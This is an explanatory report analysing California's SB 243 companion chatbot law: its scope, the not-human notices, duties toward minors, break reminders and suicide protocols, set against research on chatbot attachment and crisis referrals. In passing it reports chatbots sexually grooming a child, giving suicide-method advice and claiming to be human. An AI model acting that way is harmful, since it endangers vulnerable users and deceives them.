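Character.AI most clearly fits the definition, because its characters can act as friends or partners over many conversations. The video game exclusion would not apply even if the company called its role-play a game, because the characters can talk about almost anything. The definition does not mention age, so an adults-only companion service also qualifies.

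A general-purpose assistant with memory can act as a friend or partner if the user asks it to. Its maker would struggle to show that it is used only for productivity and research, because people also use it for personal conversation. A version that a company gives its staff for internal research is much more likely to qualify for the business exclusion.

A shop's help bot that tracks parcels and processes returns is outside the law both because it does not meet social needs and because it provides only customer service. Its exclusion is less certain if the shop gives it a personality, lets it remember customers and encourages them to chat about their lives.

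The game exclusion does not cover a character that will talk about anything, but SB 243 applies only if the character also meets the definition of a companion chatbot. If it remembers the player between sessions and can act as a confidant, the law probably applies. If it forgets everything when the session ends, coverage depends on whether the definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship or only gives it as an example. The studio could avoid the question by limiting the character's conversation to the game, if the restrictions work reliably.

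A smart speaker running a language model can hold an open conversation, offer comfort and, if it has a memory, ask about something the user mentioned last week. Those features make it more like a companion and harder to exclude from the law. Its manufacturer could argue that it uses memory only for practical details such as shopping lists. The speaker exclusion would not cover the same assistant in a phone app, because the app is not a stand-alone device.

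School tutoring bots are the hardest to classify because SB 243 has no exclusion for education. Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges and employers, but these apply only to its own rules and don't cover schools. A tutor that explains algebra and declines other subjects resembles the mock interview tool that committee staff thought was outside the definition. VonCannon and colleagues are more concerned about "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students, support them emotionally and keep a conversation going over time. Such a tutor could well meet a student's social needs.

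It may also be unclear who counts as the operator of a school's tutoring bot. The obvious candidate is the company that runs the tutoring service. A public school district might also be an operator, but only if it is a "person". California's 2018 bot law expressly includes government agencies in its definition of "person", but SB 243's list of definitions does not include the word.

### The dispute over general-purpose assistants

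Technology companies complained about the definition throughout 2025. TechNet's Robert Boykin told a committee in July that it was "sweeping in a wide array of general-purpose systems". According to Daily Journal, he said it would cover Google's Gemini, because Gemini can hold human-like conversations, and could also cover education software. Human-like conversation alone does not meet the definition, but Boykin was probably right about Gemini, which can also act as a friend.

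The committee's staff were more worried about emotional attachment than deception, and in the California Legislature's July 2025 analysis they called it "essential" to include general-purpose models. Besides the woman who fell in love with ChatGPT, they cited a press report about a woman with schizophrenia who, according to her sister, had begun using ChatGPT heavily, stopped taking her medication and called the chatbot her "best friend".

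These cases are anecdotes, so they cannot show how often people become attached to general-purpose assistants or how often it harms them. But they suggest that ChatGPT is capable of meeting a social need, which the definition requires. The staff also noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems for detecting suicidal users and directing them to help. This weakens the coalition's complaint about cost, especially since the final law dropped the independent audits.

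The staff wrote in the same analysis that a chatbot falls within the bill if it is "designed or used in a way" that begins to fulfil emotional needs. The enacted definition has no such wording, but the maker of an assistant built purely for work could cite the passage to argue for a narrower reading, in which a theoretical ability to provide companionship is not enough. The argument would be weaker for ChatGPT, because some people use it as a companion.

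Businesses continued to object after SB 243 became law. In April 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association opposed AB 1988, a bill on how chatbots should respond to users in crisis, partly because it used SB 243's definition. The association preferred New York's definition, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Future of Privacy Forum explains that New York's law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted, while SB 243 mentions neither. A definition that names specific features is easier to apply, but a company might avoid it by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions, even if users could still form a close relationship with the chatbot.

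McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were also trying to get some key products exempted from rules in other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of state bills, all of which except Georgia's exempt web applications, a provision that could benefit Meta and Google. SB 243 has no such exemption.

By July 2026 TechNet and the committee's staff agreed that California's definition could include general-purpose assistants, but disagreed about whether it should. In a letter about the bill that became Adam's Law, TechNet complained that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems", so strict design rules would apply to a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The staff wrote in the California Legislature's analysis of 1 July that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots",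 and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

The legislature then reused the definition unchanged in Adam's Law. This is good evidence that legislators accepted its breadth, since they had received TechNet's objection. It does not determine whether a particular assistant meets the definition.

As of December 2026, no court is known to have interpreted the definition. SB 243 does not authorise any agency to clarify it through regulations, so the committee analyses are the closest thing to an official interpretation. A court may consult them if it finds the text ambiguous, but does not have to follow them. In September 2026, Eichen and Leong concluded only that the law was "likely to capture some general purpose chatbots". The first binding interpretation will probably come from a private lawsuit in which a company argues that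 its assistant is not a companion chatbot.

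## Notices that the chatbot is not human, and the duties toward known minors

An operator covered by SB 243 has two disclosure duties that concern all users and three more toward users it knows are under 18. Four of these five duties only require telling users something, so their value depends on whether that information changes what users feel or do.

### Notices that concern every user

Under section 22602(a), an operator must notify users that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person using it would be misled into believing it was human. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires the notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but sets no schedule for it, so showing it once may be enough.

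The law also gives no guidance on when a reasonable person would be misled. An app that introduces its characters as AI probably misleads few people, while a voice companion with a surname and a home town that insists it is human might mislead many. Levi and colleagues suggest that, because users can sue, companies give the notice even if they believe many customers will realise they are not talking to a person.

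The test is based on a reasonable person, so a particular user's confusion does not trigger the duty. According to a press report cited in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, the Belgian man who died after long exchanges with the chatbot Eliza had come to believe that it was a real person. If most people would have known that Eliza was a chatbot, section 22602(a) would not have required a notice for him, even though he may have needed one more than most.

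SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human, so an operator can also comply while its characters contradict the notice. In a 2025 report quoted in the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, wrote that products with reminders still have features meant to convey "humanness", and that the confusion is worse when developers train them to say they are people. A user could argue that a notice is not "clear" if the character denies it in the next message, but the statute does not settle this.

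The second disclosure, in section 22604, has no such condition. Every operator must tell users, on the app, website or other format they use to reach the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The operator does not have to say which minors or why, and this section omits the words "clear and conspicuous". The first draft of the bill required operators to contact parents, but this section does not, so a parent who never opens the app may never see the warning.

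### What an operator must do for a known minor

Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, section 22602(c) requires it to tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. At least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, the operator must also suggest a break and remind the user that the chatbot is not human.

The operator must provide the reminder "by default", which implies that someone can turn it off, and nothing in the section reserves that choice for a parent. The reminder also doesn't have to interrupt the conversation for any set length of time. A banner that a teenager dismisses in a second would probably comply if it were conspicuous enough.

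Third, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from generating "visual material" of sexually explicit conduct or directly telling the minor to take part in it. SB 243 uses the definition of such conduct from federal law on child sexual abuse material. That definition covers real or simulated sex acts and the lascivious display of genitals.

This leaves out most written erotica. If a character narrates a sex scene with a 14-year-old user but doesn't show an image or tell the child to do anything, the duty seems not to apply. The complaint in the Florida case alleges months of highly sexualised conversation, apparently in text, so this provision might not have covered much of it. A letter from 42 state attorneys general, also quoted in the committee's 2026 analysis, describes a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old and trying to convince a 12-year-old girl she was ready for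 a sexual encounter. That is closer to direct urging, but a company could still argue about the exact words.

"Reasonable measures" also sets a standard for the operator's conduct, so one explicit image does not prove a violation if the operator had sensible filters. *SB 300* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a bill by Padilla that proposed to delete both "reasonable measures" and "visual".

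### When an operator "knows" a user's age

All three duties depend on the word "knows", which SB 243 does not define. An operator clearly knows that a user is a minor if the user enters a birth date that makes them 15 and the operator stores it. It is less clear whether an operator knows when a user mentions eighth grade in a chat that no employee reads, or when the operator's software estimates that an account probably belongs to a teenager.

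Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, meaning what a company is aware of, from constructive knowledge, which also includes what it should have realised from the circumstances. The word "knows" suggests actual knowledge. Committee staff apparently read it that way, because they described SB 300's change to "actual knowledge" as a clarification. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill, said it would create a constructive knowledge standard that applied when a user was "likely underage". The bill's wording fits the staff's description better.

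If actual knowledge is the standard, a company can reduce its duties by not asking users their age. Suppose two companion apps each gain a 15-year-old user. One asks for a birth date, and the user answers truthfully. That company must give the disclosure and the reminders and take measures against sexual content, and it risks a lawsuit if it fails. The other company doesn't ask, so it has only the duties that apply to all users and less legal exposure, even though its user faces the same risks.

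This incentive has limits. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as courts do in some other areas of law, and a company that ignores obvious signs of a child's age may face claims under other laws. Some companies also adopted age checks after the law passed. But asking for a birth date doesn't guarantee protection, since a 15-year-old can claim to be 19 and the operator may not know the truth.

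The knowledge test is a reasonable way to try to avoid making every adult prove their age. In July 2025 TechNet's coalition warned that notices for minors would require companies to know "with certainty" who was a minor, and that age verification was costly and intruded on privacy. Committee staff replied that the bill did not require disclosures to minors. That was true of the July text, which required the same notices for everyone, but the September amendments added notices for known minors. Treating all users alike would have avoided both the age checks and the incentive for operators not to ask users' ages. Operators can still do this, since SB 243 allows them to send break reminders to adults too.

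### When the three-hour clock runs

The break reminder also depends on whether an interaction is "continuing", another term the statute does not define. An operator has to decide whether closing the app restarts the timer and whether switching characters begins a new interaction. The second choice matters on a service such as Character.AI, where the boy in the Texas case allegedly talked to several characters.

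The committee's July 2025 analysis put average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day, a figure from Demandsage, a website that compiles company statistics. The figure covers all users, so it is only a rough guide to how long teenagers spend on such apps, but it is useful for illustrating how the reminder works. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, so the example below assumes a similar app that admits them.

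The number of reminders a known minor receives depends on what the operator counts. For example, one known minor might use the app for two hours a day, in half-hour sittings starting at 7 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. Another might use it for five hours a day, in two-and-a-half-hour sittings starting at 1 p.m. and 6 p.m.

| What the operator counts | Two hours a day in four sittings | Five hours a day in two sittings |
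|---|---|---|
| Each sitting separately | None | None |
| Total use in a day | None | One a day |
| Total use, carried over from day to day | Two every three days | Five every three days |
| Clock time since the day's first message, including gaps | Three a day | One a day |

If the operator counts each sitting separately, neither teenager sees a reminder, even though one spends most of the afternoon and evening on the app. If it adds up each day's use, the heavier user gets reminders but the typical one doesn't. If it counts the gaps between sittings as part of the interaction, the typical user gets more reminders than the heavier one, which makes little sense for a rule about taking breaks.

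The legislative history favours the first method. Staff described the July draft as requiring a notice after three hours of "continuous engagement", which suggests a single long session. That draft used "ongoing" where the law uses "continuing", but the words mean much the same. A daily total would serve the rule's purpose better, and operators are free to use one because three hours is only the maximum gap between reminders.

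Even if the hours were counted as a daily total, someone who uses the app for two hours a day would not get the reminder. The version of Adam's Law that the committee considered in July 2026 set much lower thresholds, with default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change.

### Whether knowing that a chatbot is artificial prevents attachment

The best evidence for a notice comes from people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. Each participant spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to a set of questions with a partner. Some of the partners' answers came from people and others from a language model playing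 a fictional student. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-point scale of overlapping circles.

In the second study, which used 334 of the students and only personal questions, the researchers also varied whether they told participants that the partner was a human or an AI. Average closeness was 4.17 when they called the partner human and 3.72 when they called it an AI, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even when participants believed from the start that the partner was an AI, closeness rose by about one point during the exchange.

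This supports section 22602(a) in the cases it covers, where a user would be misled. Such cases occur. Of the 359 people recruited for the first study, only six were excluded for doubting the story that they were in a live exchange. But the experiment compared people who believed their partner was human with people who believed it was an AI, so it does not show how a notice affects users who already know they are talking to an AI.

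Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that situation more directly. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults had short conversations with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card identifying the content as AI-generated before the chat and a banner throughout it. The label made almost no difference:

- Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it.
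- The two groups' ratings of warmth toward the chatbot differed by 1.35 points out of 100, which was not a meaningful difference by the limits the researchers had set in advance.
- In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it added very little to what they already knew. The result also suggests that the notice in section 22602(a) may rarely apply to an ordinary assistant without a human persona, because few reasonable people would be misled. A short political argument is different from months of role-play with a fictional girlfriend, so the result may not hold for companion chatbots.

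People who use companion apps can become attached to a chatbot they know is not human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active users of Replika, which openly sells AI companions, rate their companion as closer and more supportive than a close friend. They also expect to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology in the comparison, though less than losing a pet.

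A larger trial shows that attachment can depend on how the chatbot behaves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 percentage points higher on sadness at the end of conversations and about 10 points higher on feeling understood than those with the relationship-avoiding versions. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. The finding supports regulating how companion chatbots behave, the approach the legislature abandoned when it cut the bill's limits on engagement tactics.

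A user can also know that a chatbot is software and still think it has feelings. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 participants for 21 days and found that companion use did not significantly change their social health or relationships overall. But participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. New York's reminder states that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", while California's need only state that the chatbot is artificial and not human.

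### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders could make things worse. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. UW-Milwaukee summarises their case in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

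They think a reminder could increase attachment, since people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or spread their secrets around school. Stressing that the listener is artificial could therefore encourage more confiding, which tends to strengthen the bond. Some users also feel supported by a companion but sad that it isn't real, and a reminder could distress them by drawing attention to that sadness. Laestadius said a reminder could make an isolated person feel "even more alone".

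Their most serious concern is that a vulnerable user might consider suicide as a way to join a companion if a notice stresses that it does not exist in this world. Campos-Castillo told Higley, in *Ask the expert* (2026), that two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She acknowledged that it was unclear whether this interest led to the chatbot use or whether stress and mental health problems led to both.

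None of this evidence shows that a reminder has harmed anyone, and the paper presents an argument, not an experiment. Its two main claims are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is artificial, a notice gives them no new information, so it is not obvious why it should distress them. Both claims can be true only if a notice can hurt by reminding users of a painful fact at a bad moment. This is plausible, and if so, the timing of a reminder would matter more than its content.

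SB 243 handles the timing of reminders badly. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to work out when operators should pause them, because a notice is probably riskier during a conversation about loneliness than during small talk. Under section 22602(c), a three-hour reminder may come due while a teenager is describing a crisis. The operator may send it early, at a calmer point, but cannot delay it until the crisis has passed. The risk to isolated adults is smaller in California than in New York, where the recurring reminder applies to all users.

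### Whether break prompts reduce use

No published trial appears to have tested a three-hour reminder on teenagers using a companion chatbot. The closest large body of evidence is on gambling, where operators have used on-screen messages for years. The comparison is loose because gambling involves money and chance, but people can spend longer than they intended on both.

Auer and Griffiths studied 1.6 million sessions on a real gambling site for *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (2015). After 1,000 consecutive slot games, or roughly an hour of play, the site showed a message and players had to choose whether to continue. With a simple message, players stopped in 75 of the 11,232 sessions that reached that point, or 0.7%. The site then introduced a fuller message, telling players that few people played so long, that their chances did not improve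 with time, and that a break often helps. About 1.4% of sessions ended immediately after the fuller message.

The better message doubled the share of players who stopped, but nearly 99% kept playing. The study compared two periods instead of assigning players at random, and it counted only players who stopped immediately, so it would have missed anyone who left ten minutes later. Still, it gives little reason to expect much from a brief suggestion to take a break. SB 243 requires only such a suggestion, and it allows three times as long to pass before the suggestion appears.

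Reminders seem to work better when they refer to a limit people have chosen themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a small randomised laboratory experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit and then played a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who received a reminder kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who did not. A companion app could let a teenager choose a daily limit and then remind them of it, though SB 243 doesn't require this.

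An operator could also enforce the break. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes how the Norwegian gambling company Norsk Tipping blocks gambling for 90 seconds after an hour of play and shows a countdown on the screen. SB 243's reminder does not block the conversation.

### What the trials found about heavy use

A break reminder is useful only if long use is harmful. The study most often cited on this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

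Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and spent less time with other people. They also showed more emotional dependence and more problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. These results are adjusted for each participant's starting scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale of 1 to 5). Voice chatbots seemed to have some advantages over text at average levels of use, but these shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

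The trial does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Even heavy use in the trial was light by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Their mean age was about 40. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about a teenager who spends three hours with a companion.

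A newer experiment, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a sample of 12,365 people, about half of them in the AI group. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding and make people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

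This is stronger evidence of harm than the MIT trial, because researchers chose at random whom to ask to have the conversations. But people who talk to an AI because researchers ask them to may react differently from people who seek one out. The smaller companion study by Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect, and Kirk and colleagues found no clear benefit or harm to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. Overall, the evidence is mixed but gives some reason for concern.

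If personal conversations cause harm, the French result suggests that a habit of one a day can be enough. A user with that habit would probably never see SB 243's reminder. The three-hour interval may suit a rule against very long sessions, but none of these trials supports it as the point where use becomes harmful.

### The case for keeping the notices

Supporters of notices mostly present them as one safeguard among several. An opinion essay in Undark (2025) called for "frequent reminders" during conversations, instead of one-time disclosures, that the system has clear limits. It also said chatbots should stop reinforcing delusions and should direct users who show signs of crisis to human support. Transparency Coalition.AI similarly backed SB 243 in July 2025 for combining frequent notices, less coercive design and a suicide protocol. Evidence that notices achieve little alone does not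 refute that position, although the enacted law has no rule on coercive design.

A better argument for the notices is that teenagers may differ from adults. In its letter on SB 300, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that adolescents may find it hard to tell real relationships from sophisticated AI interactions. If so, a notice could give a 13-year-old information that nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already had. The trials described here studied adults, so they cannot test this claim. The argument is more convincing for young children than for a 17-year-old who chose an AI character from a menu.

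Repeated reminders might also help in ways that short experiments miss. A person who knows that a character is fictional can still lose sight of it during months of role-play, and regular reminders might bring it back to mind. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders could be painful. A trial that varied the wording and timing of reminders for regular companion users could help settle the disagreement.

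A notice might achieve more if it also disclosed what the operator designed the chatbot to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in that group, about half as much as in the others, and its participants rated the chatbot 5 points colder than those who saw the label alone did. The equivalent for a companion app might be a notice that the company designed the character to keep the user talking, where that is true. SB 243 does not require operators to disclose this.

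## The protocol for suicidal users

Section 22602(b) protects users of any age, unlike SB 243's duties toward known minors. An operator must prevent its companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" on suicide and self-harm.

### What the protocol must contain

As enacted, SB 243 requires the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" and to provide a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

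The rule on content covers what the chatbot writes, and would apply to the advice on suicide methods that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine. The crisis referral is triggered by what the user writes, such as the suicidal messages in the Florida case. An operator can handle one well and the other badly. In 2024 Character.AI announced a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide lifeline when they typed certain phrases, but Futurism found many characters on the service that were devoted to suicide, including some that glamorised it.

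The statute does not define suicide "content". Read literally, the word could include a chatbot asking a user whether they are thinking about suicide, which is what prevention training tells people to do. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a common form of this training called Question, Persuade, Refer, which teaches people with no clinical background to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and direct them to it. A court would probably read the rule as covering content that encourages or assists suicide, but a cautious operator might still make its chatbot avoid the subject.

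California legislative committee staff wrote in their analysis of the bill's July 2025 text that the protocol must include "immediate interruption of the interaction". The enacted text does not mention interruption, so a banner that appears while the conversation continues is probably enough to comply.

The law also requires the same referral for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm without a wish to die. Clinicians treat these as distinct, though they often occur together. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, one well-supported therapy for self-harm teaches people other ways to cope with distress, while suicidal thoughts may call for a written safety plan. An operator may tailor its response to each, but the law does not require it to.

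SB 243 does not require staff to read worrying conversations, call emergency services or tell a parent, although Adam's Law adds stronger crisis duties for children. There is a reasonable case for leaving out emergency calls. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some people avoid helplines for fear of involuntary hospitalisation, and that a police response can be dangerous for some minorities. If users expected a chatbot to call the police, some would probably stop mentioning suicide to it.

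The law is less clear on whether an operator violates it when a sound protocol fails once. The duty is to maintain a protocol, which suggests that one missed notification is not a violation. But the protocol must work "by providing a notification" if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and a user who received none could argue that the operator violated the section.

### How detection and referral work

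An operator first needs software that can recognise a suicidal message. The simplest kind looks for fixed phrases, which is fast but misses suicidal messages worded differently and flags jokes and song lyrics that contain those phrases. Most current systems use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples that scores each message on how likely it is to express suicidal thoughts. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator, the system shows a crisis referral, changes the chatbot's reply or does both.

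Some systems combine these methods. A small companion app's *Safety & Crisis Support* page, written with SB 243 in mind, describes one such system. A keyword scanner checks every message, and a language model then evaluates context and tone. If either finds a crisis signal, the app shows a card with hotline numbers. The user can dismiss the card, but it returns if a new signal appears. The app also instructs the character to respond with empathy and to drop the role-play if safety requires it.

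A classifier can score a single message, a whole conversation or a user's conversations over several weeks. Scoring more messages together can catch risk that no single message reveals, but the operator has to store and analyse more private material. Soon after SB 243 passed, the Future of Privacy Forum warned that operators might need to retain sensitive mental health information to comply. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson adds that a software guess about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act.

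SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", without specifying which methods qualify. The requirement is in the section on annual reports, but the reports' start date of July 2027 does not apply to it, so it is probably already in effect. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate method of predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. The uncertainty about which methods qualify could matter if a company challenges the law as too vague.

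SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so an operator does not have to predict who will attempt suicide, which even clinicians cannot do reliably. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suicidal thoughts are harder to detect when the user expresses them indirectly. In one test that Hanson describes, a user wrote of wondering about death without any plan, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

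### Missed cases and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

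OpenAI warned that these estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. The estimates also cover just one general-purpose assistant. The rates could be higher on a companion app, where more of the conversation is personal.

Because suicidal messages are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives one million messages, of which 500 (0.05%) express suicidal thoughts. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 450 suicidal messages, miss 50, and raise 9,995 false alarms. Only 450 of the 10,445 flagged messages, or about 4%, would express suicidal thoughts.

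The operator can change this balance by moving the threshold. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Threshold | Suicidal messages caught, of 500 | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 490 | 10 | 49,975 | 1% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4% |
| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 350 | 150 | About 1,000 | 26% |

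The best threshold depends on what an alert does. If it only shows a hotline number, a false alarm briefly annoys the user, so a low threshold makes sense, though people could start ignoring the banners if too many are irrelevant. If an alert sends the conversation to staff, false alarms do much more harm. At five minutes each, the 10,445 alerts from the middle threshold would take about 870 hours to review, and employees would read thousands of private conversations that were flagged by mistake.

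An operator can therefore show a banner at a low threshold and involve staff only after a stricter check. Suppose a second classifier examines the 10,445 alerts, keeps 90% of the correct ones and removes 95% of the false ones. That leaves 405 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so nearly half of the alerts staff read are correct. However, the second classifier also wrongly removes another 45 suicidal messages, which staff never see.

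False alarms also add up over time. If each ordinary message has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Repetition also improves detection, because the classifier has several chances to flag a person who mentions suicide several times.

SB 243 does not set a threshold or a maximum error rate. Two operators could use the high and low thresholds in the table and both have a protocol, though one would miss 15 times as many suicidal messages as the other. They would also report different numbers of referrals to the state.

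### What operators have published

The published protocols vary in detail and approach. The table compares descriptions from four companies. Anthropic describes its protocol for Claude, a general-purpose assistant, and Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, a conversational chatbot. CHAI's *Safety Center* covers a companion app. The details for ChatGPT come from product announcements, including OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

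| Product | Detection | Chatbot's reply | Crisis referral | Involvement of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Automated systems in the consumer app | Stays supportive and encourages human help | Banner with services for the user's region | Internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as user reports |
| CHAI | Scans every user message | Refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply | Notification about crisis services | None described |
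| Pi | Method not described | Acknowledges distress; may interrupt or pause the conversation | Directs the user to local services | None described |
| ChatGPT | Automated monitoring | Refuses harmful requests and tries to calm the situation | Local helplines | Trained reviewers decide whether to alert a trusted contact |

The protocols differ mainly in whether the conversation continues. CHAI may refuse to reply, and Pi may pause the chat to give the user a break, while Claude is designed to keep offering support. Saltz and Leibowicz found a similar split among the larger companies in February 2026. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI emphasised exercises that help a distressed user focus on their surroundings.

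Either approach can meet section 22602(b). A chatbot that ends the conversation cannot encourage harmful behaviour, but it may leave someone alone at the worst moment. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself harm them. Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These self-reports do not prove that the chatbot was the cause, but they are a reason for caution about a rule that simply makes the chatbot stop responding.

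Claude's protocol goes further than the statute because its banner can also appear when a user asks how to help someone else or discusses fiction with strong themes of suicide. Neither user is clearly expressing suicidal thoughts, so the law may not require a referral. The banner will sometimes appear to a novelist who does not need it, but it can also reach people who find it easier to talk about a character or a "friend" than about themselves.

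Human review is most developed in ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, which began to roll out in May 2026. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short alert that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

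The trusted contact feature does more than SB 243 requires, and the human check is sensible because a false alert would reveal something private. But the feature can help only users who set it up in advance, and an hour may be too long in an emergency. OpenAI already offered similar alerts to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. Before the trusted contact feature, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred suicide cases to the police or connected users directly with human support.

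The protocols for Claude, CHAI and Pi are not detailed enough for an outsider to judge how well they work. None gives a detection threshold or error rate, and CHAI's is only a few sentences long. Claude's and Pi's refer to "evidence-based" methods without naming any, though Anthropic links to a separate post on how it evaluates its systems. The statute requires operators to publish "details" but does not specify which, so a short description may be enough to comply.

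### How chatbots reply to a suicidal user

Recent general-purpose models almost always offer a referral when someone states suicidal thoughts plainly. The largest test of this is *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Clinicians wrote 15 opening messages, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. Nearly all the first referrals named a specific service.

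This is close to what SB 243 asks for, and it suggests that the basic referral is now easy for the makers of large models. The researchers then had the simulated user decline. The script contained up to ten refusals, and each conversation moved on when the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The results varied enormously:

- Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94.
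- Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.
- In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. The average roughly halved in both of the OpenAI pairs.

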